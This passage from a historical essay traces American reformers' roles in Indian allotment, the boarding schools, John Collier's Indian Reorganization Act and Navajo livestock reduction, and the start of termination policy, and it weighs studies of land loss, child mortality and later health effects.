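The association summarized the ruling as meaning that Indians living as tribes had "practically no rights whatever which Congress is bound to respect". It admitted that this had at first been startling, but predicted that the decision would do more than anything else to break up the tribes and develop the Indian as an individual. The association had paid for a lawyer to defend the treaty, and four years later it found a reason to welcome the loss. It wanted the government to treat tribes honestly while they existed, but it also wanted the tribes to break up.

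After the ruling, Congress no longer needed a tribe's consent, and the association could do little more than bargain over the price. A 1904 bill proposed to open 416,000 acres of the Rosebud Sioux reservation at $2.50 an acre. The Sioux there wanted $5 and appealed to the association, which found their price reasonable. It took the matter to President Theodore Roosevelt, who threatened a veto, and the sponsors agreed to $4 for land sold in the first six months. The association claimed that this brought the Sioux about $800,000 more than the first offer, but an extra $1.50 an acre on all 416,000 acres comes to only $624,000. In 1907 Congress opened nearly a million more acres of the reservation, and the association got the starting price raised from $5 to $6 an acre.

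The association also won cases for individuals. When a Montana court sentenced Spotted Hawk, a Northern Cheyenne, to hang for a murder that another man had confessed to, the association paid for the appeal that freed him. In California it put up bonds to fight evictions in court, and it pressed Congress for money to buy homes for landless Indians. These accounts come from its own fundraising pamphlet and probably exaggerate its role, but few other organizations could hire a lawyer for people in such trouble.

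### Early release from trust

The 25-year trust was the Act's main protection against swindlers, and Congress soon began to weaken it. In 1902 Congress let heirs sell land they had inherited. The association asked for advertised sales to the highest bidder, and the Indian Bureau agreed. The association also found a serious gap in the original law, which let the secretary of the interior cancel anyone's allotment before the 25 years were up. The secretary had decided in 1900 that he had this power, and the Supreme Court supported him. Brosius drafted a bill to end it, and Congress passed the bill in 1904, seventeen years after the Act was supposed to have given Indians secure titles.

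The Burke Act of 1906 delayed citizenship for most new allottees until they had full title to their land. It also allowed the secretary of the interior to end the trust early and grant full title to anyone he judged "competent". The reformers of 1887 had promised to free Indians from such control by officials.

Full title was worth about twenty times an average person's yearly income, according to *Land Allotment and Native American Households During the Assimilation Era* (Dippel and Frye, 2020). It also put the land at risk, because owners could now sell or mortgage it or lose it for unpaid taxes, and buyers were often waiting. Some Indians applied for full title because they needed money or wanted to run their own affairs. From 1917, the Indian Bureau also issued it to many people who had not asked for it, on the theory that those with less than half Indian ancestry were competent to manage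 their land.

### How 90 million acres went

Indian land fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Estimates of the loss range from 86 million to just over 90 million acres, depending on what one counts as Indian land. The losses fall into two main groups:

- About 60 million acres went as surplus land or in other cessions to the government.
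- About 27 million acres were individual allotments that passed out of Indian ownership, mostly after the owners or their heirs had received full title. This was about two-thirds of all the land that the government had allotted.

Even if every allottee had kept every acre, the tribes would still have lost about 60 million acres. Reformers usually proposed better schooling or a longer trust period, but these would have addressed only the losses of individual owners, which made up less than a third of the total.

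The Act caused only part of the loss. The tribes held about 156 million acres in 1881, so they were already losing about 3 million acres a year before it passed. From 1887 to 1900 they lost between 4 and 5 million a year. Without the Act, settlers and railroads would have kept pushing for land, and Congress could have bought it through separate agreements, as it had done before. The Act sped this up by giving officials a standard way to declare most of a reservation unnecessary. Reservations with more prime farmland, which settlers wanted most, went through allotment sooner, according to research that Choices reports.

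### Deaths, wealth and farming

Miller, Shane and Snipp studied whether allotment affected mortality. The 1910 census asked Indians when they had received their land, and asked married women how many children they had borne and how many were still alive. The researchers compared women from the same tribe, adjusting for their age in 1910, number of births and whether they spoke English. A woman who received an allotment at 18 had spent more of her childbearing years under the policy than one who received it at 35, so any harm from allotment should have been greater among her children.

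In the revised version of their study, Miller and colleagues estimate that allotment raised the share of Indian children who died by a little more than 15%. This effect was large compared with the gap between Indians and other Americans. In 1900, Indian mothers had lost about 31% of their children, and other mothers about 19%. In the study's first version, the estimated effect was about half of that gap.

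The effect was clearest among women whom the census recorded as having mixed ancestry. Officials tended to give these women full title sooner, which suggests that losing land was part of the cause, but the difference between them and other Indian women was not statistically significant. The researchers also lacked good mortality data from before 1900, so they could not fully rule out that the families who received land early were already worse off. They checked whether women's age at a *future* allotment predicted deaths in 1900 and found little sign that it did.

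Their second result is more dramatic and much less reliable. They counted how many people born in each year appeared in the censuses of 1900 and 1910. Among young people in tribes that went through allotment between these dates, numbers fell by about a third more than in other tribes. If all the missing people had died, life expectancy would have been about 20% lower under allotment. The first version of the study put this drop at 14 years, which would mean that Indians without allotment could expect to live to about 70, when Americans as a whole could expect only about 50 years. Some of the missing people may have stopped telling census takers that they were Indian, especially those with white relatives who had left the reservation.

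An earlier study, Hacker and Haines's *American Indian Mortality in the Late Nineteenth Century*, also found higher child mortality, by about 20%, in families with allotments. But the paper notes that there is little agreement on whether federal assimilation policy helped or hindered the recovery of the Indian population in the twentieth century. The evidence that allotment shortened children's lives is fairly good, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

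Research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The decline in Native American wealth* (2024) finds that Indians' wealth per person fell by nearly half between 1912 and 1927. There was no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the fall allotment caused. A few very rich places also affect the average. In 1912, wealth per person in the Indian Bureau's districts ranged from $90 to over $600,000 in 2019 dollars.

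Farming also declined, although the purpose of the policy was to create farmers. In Minnesota, home ownership fell sharply on a reservation that the government divided, compared with one that it did not, and people moved from working their own farms to wage labor. This comparison covers only two reservations, but the result fits the general pattern. Indian farmers could not borrow against land held in trust to buy a plow or a team of horses, and those with full title could borrow but might lose the land.

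This dilemma continued long after allotment ended. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, compare plots that stayed in trust with plots that passed into full ownership to measure the long-run cost of owning land one cannot sell. They point to lost credit, less reason to invest, and more difficulty putting the land to its best use. Because they compare only two kinds of allotment, their results cannot show that full title would have been better for Indians than tribal ownership, and many of the more productive plots no longer have Indian owners.

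Inheritance made land in trust even harder to use. An allottee's heirs usually received shares in the whole plot instead of separate pieces. If each owner left four heirs, a plot of 160 acres would have 64 owners after three generations, each with a share equal to two and a half acres. The heirs had to agree on how to use the land, and often the easiest choice was to lease it to a white farmer and divide the rent.

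## Reformers and the Indian boarding schools

The reformers who promoted allotment did not expect it to work without schools. According to Teaching American History, Charles Painter warned at Lake Mohonk in 1887 that Indians released from their agents' control would become "wanderers and beggars" unless someone prepared them for citizenship.

The best-known model for such schooling, the Carlisle Indian Industrial School, was already eight years old. Richard Henry Pratt, an army officer, had been in charge of Cheyenne and other prisoners of war at Fort Marion in Florida in the 1870s, and their intelligence impressed him. He opened the school in an army barracks in Pennsylvania in 1879, and many later schools copied it.

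### Pratt's argument

In *The Advantages of Mingling Indians with Whites* (1892), a speech to a conference of charity workers, Pratt argued roughly as follows:

1. Indians are born "blank, like all the rest of us". A white baby raised among Indians would grow up with their language and customs, and an Indian baby raised among whites would grow up with theirs.
2. Indians therefore have the same abilities as whites, and only their surroundings hold them back.
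3. People learn a way of life from those they live among. Enslaved Africans had learned English and trades without schools because slavery scattered them among whites.
4. Anything that keeps Indians together therefore keeps them "savage".
5. The remedy is to take young Indians away from the tribe, teach them English, and send them to live with white families and study in public schools.

He summed this up as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man."

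Pratt applied his views consistently, which led him to attack most of the other reformers' projects. He blamed missionaries for gathering their converts into separate communities. He even disliked allotment, because Indians received plots next to one another and in some places agreed to keep holding the land in common. He wanted two or three white families to live between every two Indian families.

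Pratt's belief in equal ability was generous for 1892, when many educated Americans thought other races were inferior by birth. But the example of the two babies shows only that people learn their culture, not that one of the two cultures should disappear. Pratt assumed, without asking the people who lived it, that Indian life had nothing worth keeping.

Pratt's own evidence also counted against him. The Cherokees and their neighbors in Indian Territory had run their own schools for decades. Pratt granted that people called them civilized, but complained that they still had "no notion of joining us". So Indians could get an education and remain a nation, which Pratt regarded as a failure of their schools. He also compared Indians to European immigrants, but the immigrants had chosen to come and raised their own children. His other comparison was with slavery, which he called horrible but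 also a great blessing to Black Americans. That was a strange model for someone who said he wanted Indians to be free.

Pratt's belief that Indians had equal ability made coercion easier to justify. Someone who thought Indian children could not learn would have had little reason to take them to Pennsylvania. Pratt thought they could become anything, so he saw each year at home as a waste of their talent and parents who kept them there as standing in their way. He did not give Indian parents the authority that white parents had over their children. Rejecting theories of race was not enough to protect a family, though officials in Australia who cared a great deal about ancestry also took children away.

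### Filling the schools

Pratt recruited his first students partly by persuasion. In 1879 he told Spotted Tail, a leader of the Sioux at Rosebud, that chiefs would not have lost so much land through treaties if they had been able to read English. Spotted Tail sent several of his own children. Government officials also chose the Sioux because they thought the children would serve as hostages for their parents' good behavior. When Spotted Tail visited Carlisle the next year, a journey most parents could not make, he was angry to find the boys in uniform, drilling and doing chores, and he took his children home.

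Reformers in the East wanted a much larger system. Thomas Jefferson Morgan, a Baptist minister who became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1889, presented a plan for one at the Lake Mohonk conference that year. The plan called for compulsory attendance, and the conference supported it. Reformers also pressed Congress for money, and yearly spending on Indian schools rose from $20,000 in 1877 to nearly $3 million in 1900.

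In March 1891 Congress authorized the commissioner of Indian affairs to enforce school attendance. An 1893 law let the secretary of the interior stop the rations that a family drew for a child of eight or older who had not attended school in the past year. White children were also subject to compulsory schooling laws, but most lived at home, and their families did not depend on the government for food. By 1895 Congress had forbidden officials to send children to schools in another state without a parent's consent, or to obtain that consent by withholding rations. Officials could still make children attend schools closer to home.

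Officials also used soldiers to take children. *Federal Indian Boarding School Initiative Investigative Report, Vol. II* (Newland, 2024) describes how troops entered the Hopi villages on Third Mesa in Arizona on December 28, 1890, and took 104 children for the school at Keams Canyon. Congress did not authorize compulsory attendance until two months later. In November 1894, two cavalry companies arrested 19 Hopi leaders who had refused to send more children. The government held the men on Alcatraz Island until the following September.

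### From arrival to return

Bryan Newland, the assistant secretary for Indian affairs, wrote the report after he and other officials held public meetings with former pupils in 2022 and 2023. Most of the speakers must have attended the schools decades after Pratt left Carlisle in 1904, but much of the routine they described dated from his time.

Staff took a new pupil's clothes, washed the child, cut off any braids and handed out a uniform. Some schools gave each pupil a number. One speaker from Alaska remembered children arriving from Anaktuvuk Pass in beautiful caribou parkas, which staff burned in the furnace. A Cheyenne grandfather warned his grandson on the way to the bus that he would come home without his braids. Staff punished children, even those who knew no English, for speaking their own languages, sometimes by washing their mouths with lye soap.

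Pupils marched to meals and lessons. They typically spent half the day on reading, writing and arithmetic, and the other half working in fields, kitchens and workshops. Schools called the work vocational training, but Newland finds that they also relied on the children's labor because the government gave them too little money. One man's family said he had looked after the garden, sheep and cows at his school and never learned much.

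Under the "outing system", which Carlisle started, schools placed pupils with white families, usually Quakers at first, to work and learn how the families lived. Pratt valued this part of Carlisle most. A 1928 government-commissioned study led by Lewis Meriam compared the system to parole from a correctional institution. It quoted an Indian who suspected that schools sent children out to work when money for food ran short.

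Pratt hoped his pupils would settle among whites, but most of them went back to their families. Some had lost their language and could no longer talk to their grandparents, while others had kept it but missed what they would have learned at home. Walkie Charles, who attended the Wrangell school in Alaska, said that when he later taught at a university, he could not answer some of his students' questions about his own culture (Schafer and Bennett-Begaye, 2026, *Advocates, legislators urge passage of boarding school healing bill*). He had been away at school at the age when he should have learned the answers.

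### Counting the schools and the dead

The Interior Department published its first investigation of the schools in 2022 and its second in 2024. It counted schools that housed and taught pupils, received federal support and operated before 1969. Churches ran about half of these schools. *Rep. Sharice Davids, Native Leaders, Survivors Urge Passage of Indian Boarding School* (2026), a press release, gives a wider count of more than 526 schools.

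The Washington Post's *More Than 3,100 Students Died at Schools Built to Crush Native American* followed in December 2024. Its reporters used records from the National Archives and outside researchers as well as the department's findings.

| Count | Schools | Deaths | Burial sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, 2022 | 408 | more than 500 | 53 |
| Interior Department, 2024 | 417 | at least 973 | 74 |
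| The Washington Post, 2024 | not a full count | 3,104 | 66 more |

The department had acknowledged that its own figures were too low. The Post's count is probably too low as well, partly because schools often sent sick children home to die. Pember reports that the Post found a cause of death for about 1,500 pupils, and that infectious disease killed three in four of them. Others froze or drowned while running away.

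Nobody can yet turn these counts into a death rate, because the 18,624 pupils the department identified by name are only a fraction of those who attended. Many Indian children also died at home in these years, so some of the pupils would have died anyway. But crowded dormitories helped tuberculosis spread, and parents were usually too far away to look after a sick child or attend the funeral.

About 180 children were still buried at Carlisle when the department wrote its report. Spotted Tail and other Rosebud parents had asked for their children's remains in May 1881, and the army returned nine of them in July 2021. In *Investigation reveals higher death toll at Native American boarding schools*, a Post reporter told Brangham and Hudgins that people from the Fort Belknap reservation in Montana went in 2024 to bring home the remains of Almeda Heavy Hair, who had gone to Carlisle in 1890.

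The department estimated that Congress had made $23.3 billion (in 2023 dollars) available for the schools and related policies between 1871 and 1969. This figure is a poor measure of what the schools cost because it includes some money for public schools and welfare, and leaves out treaty funds and the value of the children's work.

### Since the apology

President Joe Biden formally apologized for the schools in October 2024, and that December he made part of the Carlisle site a national monument. Newland had recommended an apology and had also urged the government to spend at least as much on repairing the damage as it had spent on the schools. Congress has provided far less than that. In April 2025, under President Donald Trump, the National Endowment for the Humanities canceled at least $1.6 million in grants for projects on the schools' history.

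By June 2026, an oral history project had recorded interviews with more than 360 former pupils in 19 states (Spears, 2026, *As Native American boarding schools project ends, survivors describe feeling honored*). The Library of Congress will keep them. In September, Schafer (2026) reported in *Eleven graves of Indian Boarding School students uncovered* that researchers had identified the graves of at least 11 girls from a federally funded school in Milwaukee.

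A bill to create a national commission on the schools has support from both parties, but Congress had not passed it as of December 3, 2026, and an earlier version stalled. On December 1, Ramona Klein, who attended the Fort Totten school in North Dakota, said on the Capitol steps that she was at the end of her life and begged lawmakers to pass the bill.

### Long-term effects

The most detailed health research comes from Ursula Running Bear and colleagues, who studied members of Northern Plains tribes. As Newland summarizes their results, adults who had attended boarding school reported 44% more chronic health problems in the past year than those who had not, and were more than three times as likely to have had cancer and 81% more likely to have diabetes. Pupils who had few family visits, had to attend church or could not practice their culture were in worse health as adults than other pupils.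 This suggests that the way schools treated children affected their later health, in addition to any effect of being sent away.

Other results were less clear. People whose fathers had attended reported 36% more chronic problems, but a mother's attendance made no separate difference. Newland suggests that men may have suffered more abuse at school and passed on the effects through changes in how their children's genes work. This is speculative, and a father who learned at school to be violent or distant could harm his children's health simply through how he raised them. Newland quotes two estimates of the effect of attendance on general physical health, and only one is statistically distinguishable from zero. Children from poor or troubled families may also have been more likely to go to boarding school, which would make the schools look more harmful than they were.

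In a 2018 study, the economist Matthew Gregg found some apparent benefits. Reservations that had sent a larger share of their children to distant boarding schools later had higher incomes, less poverty and more high school graduates. They also had more people who spoke only English. But Gregg compared reservations, so his results cannot show whether the pupils themselves were better off, and they leave out those who died.

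Even if the schooling raised incomes, children may not have had to leave home to get it. The government also ran day schools on the reservations, and their pupils went home in the afternoon. In 1904 the Indian Bureau called day schools the most important part of Indian education.

### Pupils who spoke for themselves

Former pupils disagreed about the schools, and some changed their minds. Luther Standing Bear, one of Carlisle's first pupils, volunteered to go in 1879 to prove his courage, and half expected to die there. He later worked for Pratt and admired him. But in 1933 he wrote that if he had a child to bring up, he would raise the child as an Indian.

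Zitkala-Ša, a Yankton Sioux writer, begged her mother to let her go to a Quaker school in Indiana. When she arrived, she tried to escape having her hair cut by hiding under a bed. She taught at Carlisle in the late 1890s and then published essays attacking such schools, which infuriated Pratt.

Later pupils were also divided. A Vietnam veteran told the department that he had once asked former pupils of the Sherman school in California to tell him everything bad about it, and they would not talk to him. His mother explained that the school was all they had had. They had made their friends there, and many had met their husbands or wives.

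These friendships crossed tribal lines, and English gave pupils a common language. In 1911 a group of educated Indians founded the Society of American Indians in Columbus, Ohio. The founders included Charles Dagenett, a Carlisle graduate, and Luther's brother Henry Standing Bear, also a former Carlisle pupil. White supporters could join as associates, but only Indians could vote. At Lake Mohonk, by contrast, white reformers had run the meetings.

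Pratt had boasted that Carlisle "planted treason to the tribe". Many of the society's members shared his dislike of reservations, and they campaigned for citizenship and for the right of tribes to sue the government. But they disagreed about whether to abolish the Indian Bureau, which employed some of them, and by the early 1920s the society was fading. Zitkala-Ša, its former secretary, later helped investigate how guardians and lawyers in Oklahoma were robbing Indian children of oil-rich land.

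## John Collier and the reformers who reversed allotment, 1922–1945

In the early 1920s most white organizations that tried to help Indians still wanted them to assimilate. The reformers who rejected this aim first came together in New Mexico, over the Pueblos' land. The Pueblos lived in about twenty farming towns, each with its own government, and held their land in common.

### The Bursum Bill

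New Mexico's territorial courts had let the Pueblos sell land like anyone else, and settlers had bought some of it and occupied more. In 1913 the Supreme Court decided that the Pueblos were under federal guardianship, which put the settlers' titles in doubt. About 3,000 people claimed land within the Pueblo grants. In July 1922 Senator Holm Bursum of New Mexico introduced a bill to settle the matter in their favor, at the request of Albert Fall, the secretary of the interior. Philp (1968), in *John Collier and The American Indian 1920-1945*, describes its main terms:

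- Settlers with "color of title", meaning a document that looked like a deed even if it was invalid, would get the land if they could show continuous possession.
- Settlers with no document would get it if they had been there since June 1900.
- The court would have to accept as evidence a 1913 survey that recorded any claim a person chose to make against the Pueblos.
- The Pueblos would receive cash or nearby public farmland, of which there was none.
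- A federal court would decide questions about the Pueblos' internal government.

Francis Wilson, a Santa Fe lawyer, estimated that the Pueblos would lose 60,000 acres. Horn's *The Cause of Every American Artist* describes how Bursum and Fall kept the bill out of the press and consulted none of the Pueblos.

The General Federation of Women's Clubs, which had two million members, found out about it anyway. Stella Atwood, who ran its Indian Welfare Committee, had come to know several Indians while serving on a draft board in the First World War. In 1922 she hired John Collier as a researcher. Collier had spent years helping immigrants in New York keep their customs, and a visit to Taos Pueblo in 1920 had convinced him that the Pueblos still lived in a communal way that industrial America had lost. The novelist D. H. Lawrence, who lived next door to him at Taos, feared that Collier would destroy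 the Indians with his "egotistic benevolent volition".

Collier and Antonio Luhan, a Taos man, went from pueblo to pueblo explaining the bill. Cochiti Pueblo then called a general meeting, and on November 5, 1922, 121 delegates gathered at Santo Domingo as the All Pueblo Council. They appealed to the American people to stop the bill and chose a delegation to go to Washington. Collier helped organize the meeting and typed the appeal, and a rival reformer later accused him of using the council as his "personal instrument". He did influence it heavily, but the Pueblos had governed themselves long before he arrived and had their own reasons to object to losing their land.

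Atwood's committee sent Congress a critical analysis of the bill and paid Wilson to represent the Pueblos. Artists and writers in Santa Fe and Taos published many articles in national magazines. In Washington, Isador Abeita, a delegate from Isleta, told senators that the Pueblos had been civilized until white people came and disrupted their way of life. The Senate had already asked the House to send back the bill, which never became law.

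Some of the artists had their own interests in mind. They painted the Pueblos for a living, and Horn quotes the writer Mary Austin telling an audience that the Pueblos were valuable to the average American "as a diversion, as a spectacle, as a form of entertainment".

### A partial victory

In May 1923 Collier and his allies founded the American Indian Defense Association in New York, with Collier as its executive secretary. They soon quarreled over a compromise bill, which Wilson and the Santa Fe reformers supported because many settlers had bought land in good faith when the courts allowed it. Collier answered that the Pueblos could not lose their land through the passage of time while they were under federal guardianship. He defeated the compromise and tried to push its supporters out of his association.

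The Pueblo Lands Act of June 1924 gave neither side all it wanted. Settlers who had paid taxes on the land could keep it if they had held it since 1902 with a document supporting their claim, or since 1889 without one. The government would pay the Pueblos for land and water that it should have recovered for them. Horn presents the Act as an expansion of Pueblo rights, but according to Philp's account of its terms, it also confirmed many settlers' claims.

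The board that carried out the Act then cut the Pueblos' compensation to about $0.8 million, from the roughly $1.8 million its own appraisers had set. Collier fought this for years, and in 1933 Congress added $761,954. The settlers who had to leave were often poor Hispanic farmers. Austin admitted that many of them were as innocent as the Pueblos, but the artists sided with the Pueblos.

### The right to dance

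The reformers also disagreed about religion. In 1921 Charles Burke, the commissioner of Indian affairs, told his superintendents to punish Indians who kept up dances he considered harmful. Two years later he circulated recommendations from a conference of missionaries, who wanted to limit dances to one a month, ban them for five months of the year, and keep out everyone under fifty. Sunday Magazine's *Those Doomed Indian Dances* quotes a 1923 report that Burke thought the dances took too much time, interfered with work, and were "evil and foolish".

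The Indian Rights Association supported him. It had opposed the Bursum Bill, and it also fought Fall's claim that some 22 million acres of reservation land did not belong to the Indians living there. But it still believed in assimilation, and it helped the Indian Bureau collect and circulate sworn statements that the Pueblos' secret dances were obscene. F. W. Hodge, a museum curator, asked how anyone could swear to what happened in dances that no white person had seen. Philp found no specific evidence for the charges.

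The association had a better argument when it said that pueblo officers forced Christians to take part in the dances. Some Christian Pueblos complained of this, though the Bureau had organized the council that spoke for them. But protecting people from being forced to dance did not require stopping others from dancing.

Collier thought religion mattered even more than land, because he believed the Pueblos would not survive as communities without it. In 1925 officers at Taos punished two men for entering a ceremony in the wrong clothes. The men chose one stroke of a leather strap, through a blanket, instead of a two-dollar fine. The Bureau's superintendent had nearly the whole governing body of Taos arrested just before an important ceremony, but a judge ruled that he had no jurisdiction and released them. The American Indian Defense Association publicized such cases and in 1926 helped stop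 a bill that would have let superintendents jail Indians for six months without trial.

### The Meriam Report

It was harder for officials to dismiss a study they had requested than to dismiss Collier as a troublemaker. Hubert Work, who succeeded Fall and had defended Burke's policy on dances, asked the Institute for Government Research to survey Indian affairs. Lewis Meriam's team published its findings in 1928. Hoxie's *The Goals of the Indian Reorganization Act* quotes the team's conclusion that most Indians were "poor, even extremely poor". Tuberculosis was widespread, even infants often had no milk, and 71% of Indians reported incomes below $200 a year. After forty years of allotment, few Indians were real farmers.

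Burke left office in 1929, and President Herbert Hoover replaced him with Charles Rhoads, a member of the Indian Rights Association. Collier, Meriam and an officer of that association drafted letters for the new administration to send to Congress. The letters described the damage from allotment and proposed letting tribes incorporate. So by 1930 the government and some of allotment's oldest supporters had come to doubt the policy. Hoover's officials spent more on Indian schools and health, but they never got Congress to change the law.

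### From critic to commissioner

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, Senator Joseph Robinson wanted the commissioner's job for his brother-in-law, Edgar Meritt, who had helped run the Bureau in the 1920s. Roosevelt told Robinson that every "highbrow organization" in the country was against Meritt. Harold Ickes, the new interior secretary and an early member of the American Indian Defense Association, chose Collier.

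Collier canceled millions of dollars in debts that the government had charged to Indians and stopped most sales of allotted land. In January 1934 he ordered Bureau staff to respect Indians' religious liberty and barred them from making pupils attend religious services. Missionaries accused him of promoting paganism.

His lawyers also drafted a 48-page bill to replace the Dawes Act. It would have given tribal governments wide powers, including the power to take over their members' land, and created a separate court for Indian cases. In March 1934 Collier and his staff began meeting with Indian delegates to discuss the bill. No earlier commissioner had consulted Indians so widely about a law, but Collier had already sent the bill to Congress. Crow and Blackfeet delegates who owned allotments did not want to share them with landless neighbors. Others distrusted any new plan from Washington,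 or feared for their treaties.

The Indian Rights Association also opposed the bill, because it thought self-government would keep Indians segregated and it still favored individual ownership. Time's 1935 report *Races Red Constitution* describes fierce opposition from ranchers and lumbermen who leased Indian land cheaply. Ickes threatened to dismiss Bureau employees who worked against the bill, which reminded Philp of the Bureau's arbitrary orders in the 1920s.

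### What the Act did

Congress cut the bill by more than half, and Roosevelt signed it on June 18, 1934. The first three sections of the *Indian Reorganization Act 1934* ended allotment, extended the trust on Indian land until Congress decided otherwise, and let the interior secretary return unsold surplus land to the tribes. Other sections allowed up to $2 million a year for buying land and set up a $10 million loan fund.

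A tribe could also adopt a constitution and then obtain a charter to operate as a business corporation. A tribe with a constitution could block the sale or lease of its property, hire its own lawyer and negotiate with other governments. Congress left out the proposed Indian court and barred officials from transferring allotments to a tribe without the owners' consent.

Indian landholdings, which had been shrinking since 1887, grew by about 3 million acres between March 1933 and the end of 1937, only about a thirtieth of what the tribes had lost. Congress also kept the inheritance rule that was splitting allotments among more and more heirs.

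### Counting the people who stayed home

Each tribe could vote to exempt itself from the Act. The Indian Bureau assured tribes that they would not lose any existing rights by doing so, but the National Archives' *Getting Out the Vote* (2024) describes some of the Bureau's messages to voters as heavy-handed.

The original rule also made refusal difficult. According to Haas's *Ten Years of Tribal Government Under The Indian Reorganization Act*, the Act applied unless a majority of all eligible voters voted against it. Suppose a reservation had 1,000 eligible voters, of whom 300 voted no, 100 voted yes and 600 didn't vote. The Act would apply despite the three-to-one vote against it, because the 600 counted in its favor. Some of them might have been content with the Act, but others might not have understood the question or might have refused to vote in a government election.

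In June 1935 Congress changed the rule to a majority of those voting, provided that at least 30% of eligible voters took part. This was fairer to opponents of the Act, who would have won on the 1,000-person reservation. But the new rule also applied to ratifying constitutions (Justia, *2014 US Code*, 2014). That had previously required a majority of the tribe's adults, and now little more than 15% of them could adopt a constitution.

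Haas, the Indian Service's chief lawyer, counted 258 elections, in which 181 tribes with 129,750 people accepted the Act and 77 tribes with 86,365 people rejected it. Another 14 groups came under the Act because they never held an election. Hoxie puts the yes votes at 40% of all ballots cast, though this may instead be their share of all eligible voters. Most tribes came under the Act, but these totals are weak evidence that most Indians wanted it. A tribe could not reverse its decision unless Congress changed the law.

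### The Navajo flocks

The Navajos, the largest tribe, numbered about 45,000, and most lived by raising sheep and goats. Collier believed that overgrazing was destroying their land. Rain and wind were stripping away the soil, much of which was washing into the Colorado River, where the government was building Boulder Dam (now Hoover Dam). The range could support about 560,000 sheep or their equivalent in other animals, according to a 1935 Bureau survey reported by Daily Kos (2011), but the Navajos had more than a million.

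In the autumn of 1933 Collier asked the Navajo Tribal Council to agree to smaller herds. Albert Fall had set up this council ten years earlier to approve oil leases, and many Navajos did not think it represented them. Collier had campaigned for the dismissal of the official who supervised it, yet he now relied on the council's consent. He offered more land, new schools and jobs on public works, and the council agreed.

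Congress enlarged the Arizona part of the reservation in 1934. New Mexico History's *Dennis Chavez and J. C. Morgan* describes how a campaign by Senator Chavez and Morgan, a Navajo council member, helped stall the bill to add land in New Mexico. The government went ahead with the livestock reduction. In one purchase it took 49,052 sheep and 147,787 goats for $250,000, or about $1.27 an animal. It sent the meat to hungry Indians on the northern plains, but officials also had animals killed in front of their owners. According to a Navajo memoir excerpted in Far Outliers' *Navajo Legacy of the Livestock Reduction Act* (2020), some families received less than $3 for sheep worth at least $8, and others received nothing. Reason reports that the tribe had lost half its sheep by the end.

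Navajos did not think their animals had caused the erosion, according to CNM's *Indian New Deal Navajos*. More than 150,000 sheep had already died in the harsh winter of 1932–33, and the tribe wanted its lost traditional grazing land back. In 1936 about 250 people gathered at Kayenta, where Denehotso Hattie, a nearly blind woman, pointed at the new superintendent and denounced the plan. Others were willing to compromise. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *This Day in Labor History* quotes a 1940 letter in which four Navajos told their congressman that they did not oppose grazing permits, as long as each family could keep enough animals to live on.

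If the survey was roughly right, leaving the herds alone would have hurt the Navajos too. But Collier began the reduction before the survey was finished, and he replaced animals that could feed a family for years with temporary relief jobs. A slower reduction that spared small herds and waited for the new land would have given people time to adjust.

The Navajos narrowly rejected the Indian Reorganization Act in 1935. Haas blamed false rumors that the government would use it to confiscate their sheep and goats. But the fear was reasonable, because the government was already taking their animals and, as Pember points out, the Act let the interior secretary limit livestock on Indian land. The Navajo Election Administration attributes the result mostly to the Tribal Council having urged people to vote yes.

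The vote kept out the Act but did not save the herds, because Collier never let the Navajos vote on them. The Navajos also had few friends in Washington. The reformers who had watched the Indian Bureau closely in the 1920s now worked for Collier or supported him, so the Navajos' main allies were his enemies, including missionaries who wanted to bring back assimilation.

### Did the Act save tribal government?

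Hoxie told a Senate committee in 2011 that the Indian Reorganization Act had made tribal governments a permanent part of federal policymaking and established that a person could be a citizen of both a tribe and the United States. When Congress tried to end its recognition of some tribes in the 1950s, critics' best argument was that tribal organizations opposed the move.

The Act's critics answer that it replaced Indian ways of governing with American ones. Under it, a tribe had a written constitution, decided questions by majority vote and could do business as a corporation, whether or not its members had ever made decisions that way. Clemmer (1986) notes in *Hopis, Western Shoshones, and Southern Utes* that some scholars regard the Act as the source of Indian self-determination and others regard it as a means of assimilation.

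Haas, who was defending the Act, supplied evidence for both sides. By 1947, 93 tribes and communities had constitutions and 73 had charters. He insisted that officials took "scrupulous care" to follow the Indians' wishes in drafting, but he found that many of the provisions were substantially the same. Some tribes did keep a role for their chiefs. The interior secretary had to approve each constitution and a tribe's choice of lawyer. Officials had partly ignored the tribes' right to comment on federal budgets, and some superintendents stayed away from council meetings because they did not believe in Indian self-government.

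Even so, some tribes got real power from the Act. In October 1935 the Salish and Kootenai of the Flathead reservation in Montana became the first to adopt a constitution under it, by 549 votes to 123. The Montana Power Company had stopped building a dam on their land and wanted to pay them only minimal rent. The charter they ratified in 1936 let them sue in their own name, and they prepared a $7 million claim. The company agreed to resume work and pay the rent it would have owed if it had finished the dam on time.

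Allotment and decades of rule by agents had nearly destroyed some tribes' governments, and for them a constitution was probably better than no government. A constitution was riskier for peoples whose institutions still worked. The Pueblos supported Collier's bill only as long as it left their institutions alone. A tribe could also organize outside the Act, as the Navajos did in 1938 when they elected a new 74-member council and made Morgan, Collier's old opponent, its chairman.

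Allotment might well have ended without Collier, since Hoover's officials had already turned against it. They had also suggested that tribes incorporate, but Collier got a law through Congress and then spent years defending it. Senator Burton Wheeler, who had sponsored the law, tried to repeal it in 1937. By the time Collier left office in 1945, his adviser D'Arcy McNickle, who had grown up on the Flathead reservation, had helped found the National Congress of American Indians, through which Indians from many tribes could lobby Congress for themselves.

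## Allies of the Red Power movement, 1964–1978

The National Congress of American Indians, which represented the tribes, was less than ten years old in August 1953, when the U.S. Congress resolved to end the government's special relationship with them as fast as it could. Under this policy, which officials called termination, a tribe lost its federal recognition, the tax exemption on its land, its federal services and most of its power to govern itself. According to Weinman's *Mutual Empowerment in the "Power Era"* (2022), more than a hundred tribes lost their recognition in these years.

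Supporters described termination as a matter of equality. Its chief promoter, Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, compared it to the Emancipation Proclamation, much as speakers at Lake Mohonk had described allotment. The Indian Bureau also moved more than 100,000 people from reservations to cities, promising them housing, training and jobs. *Roots of Contemporary Native American Activism* (Johnson, 1996) reports that the training was supposed to last about three months but often lasted three weeks.

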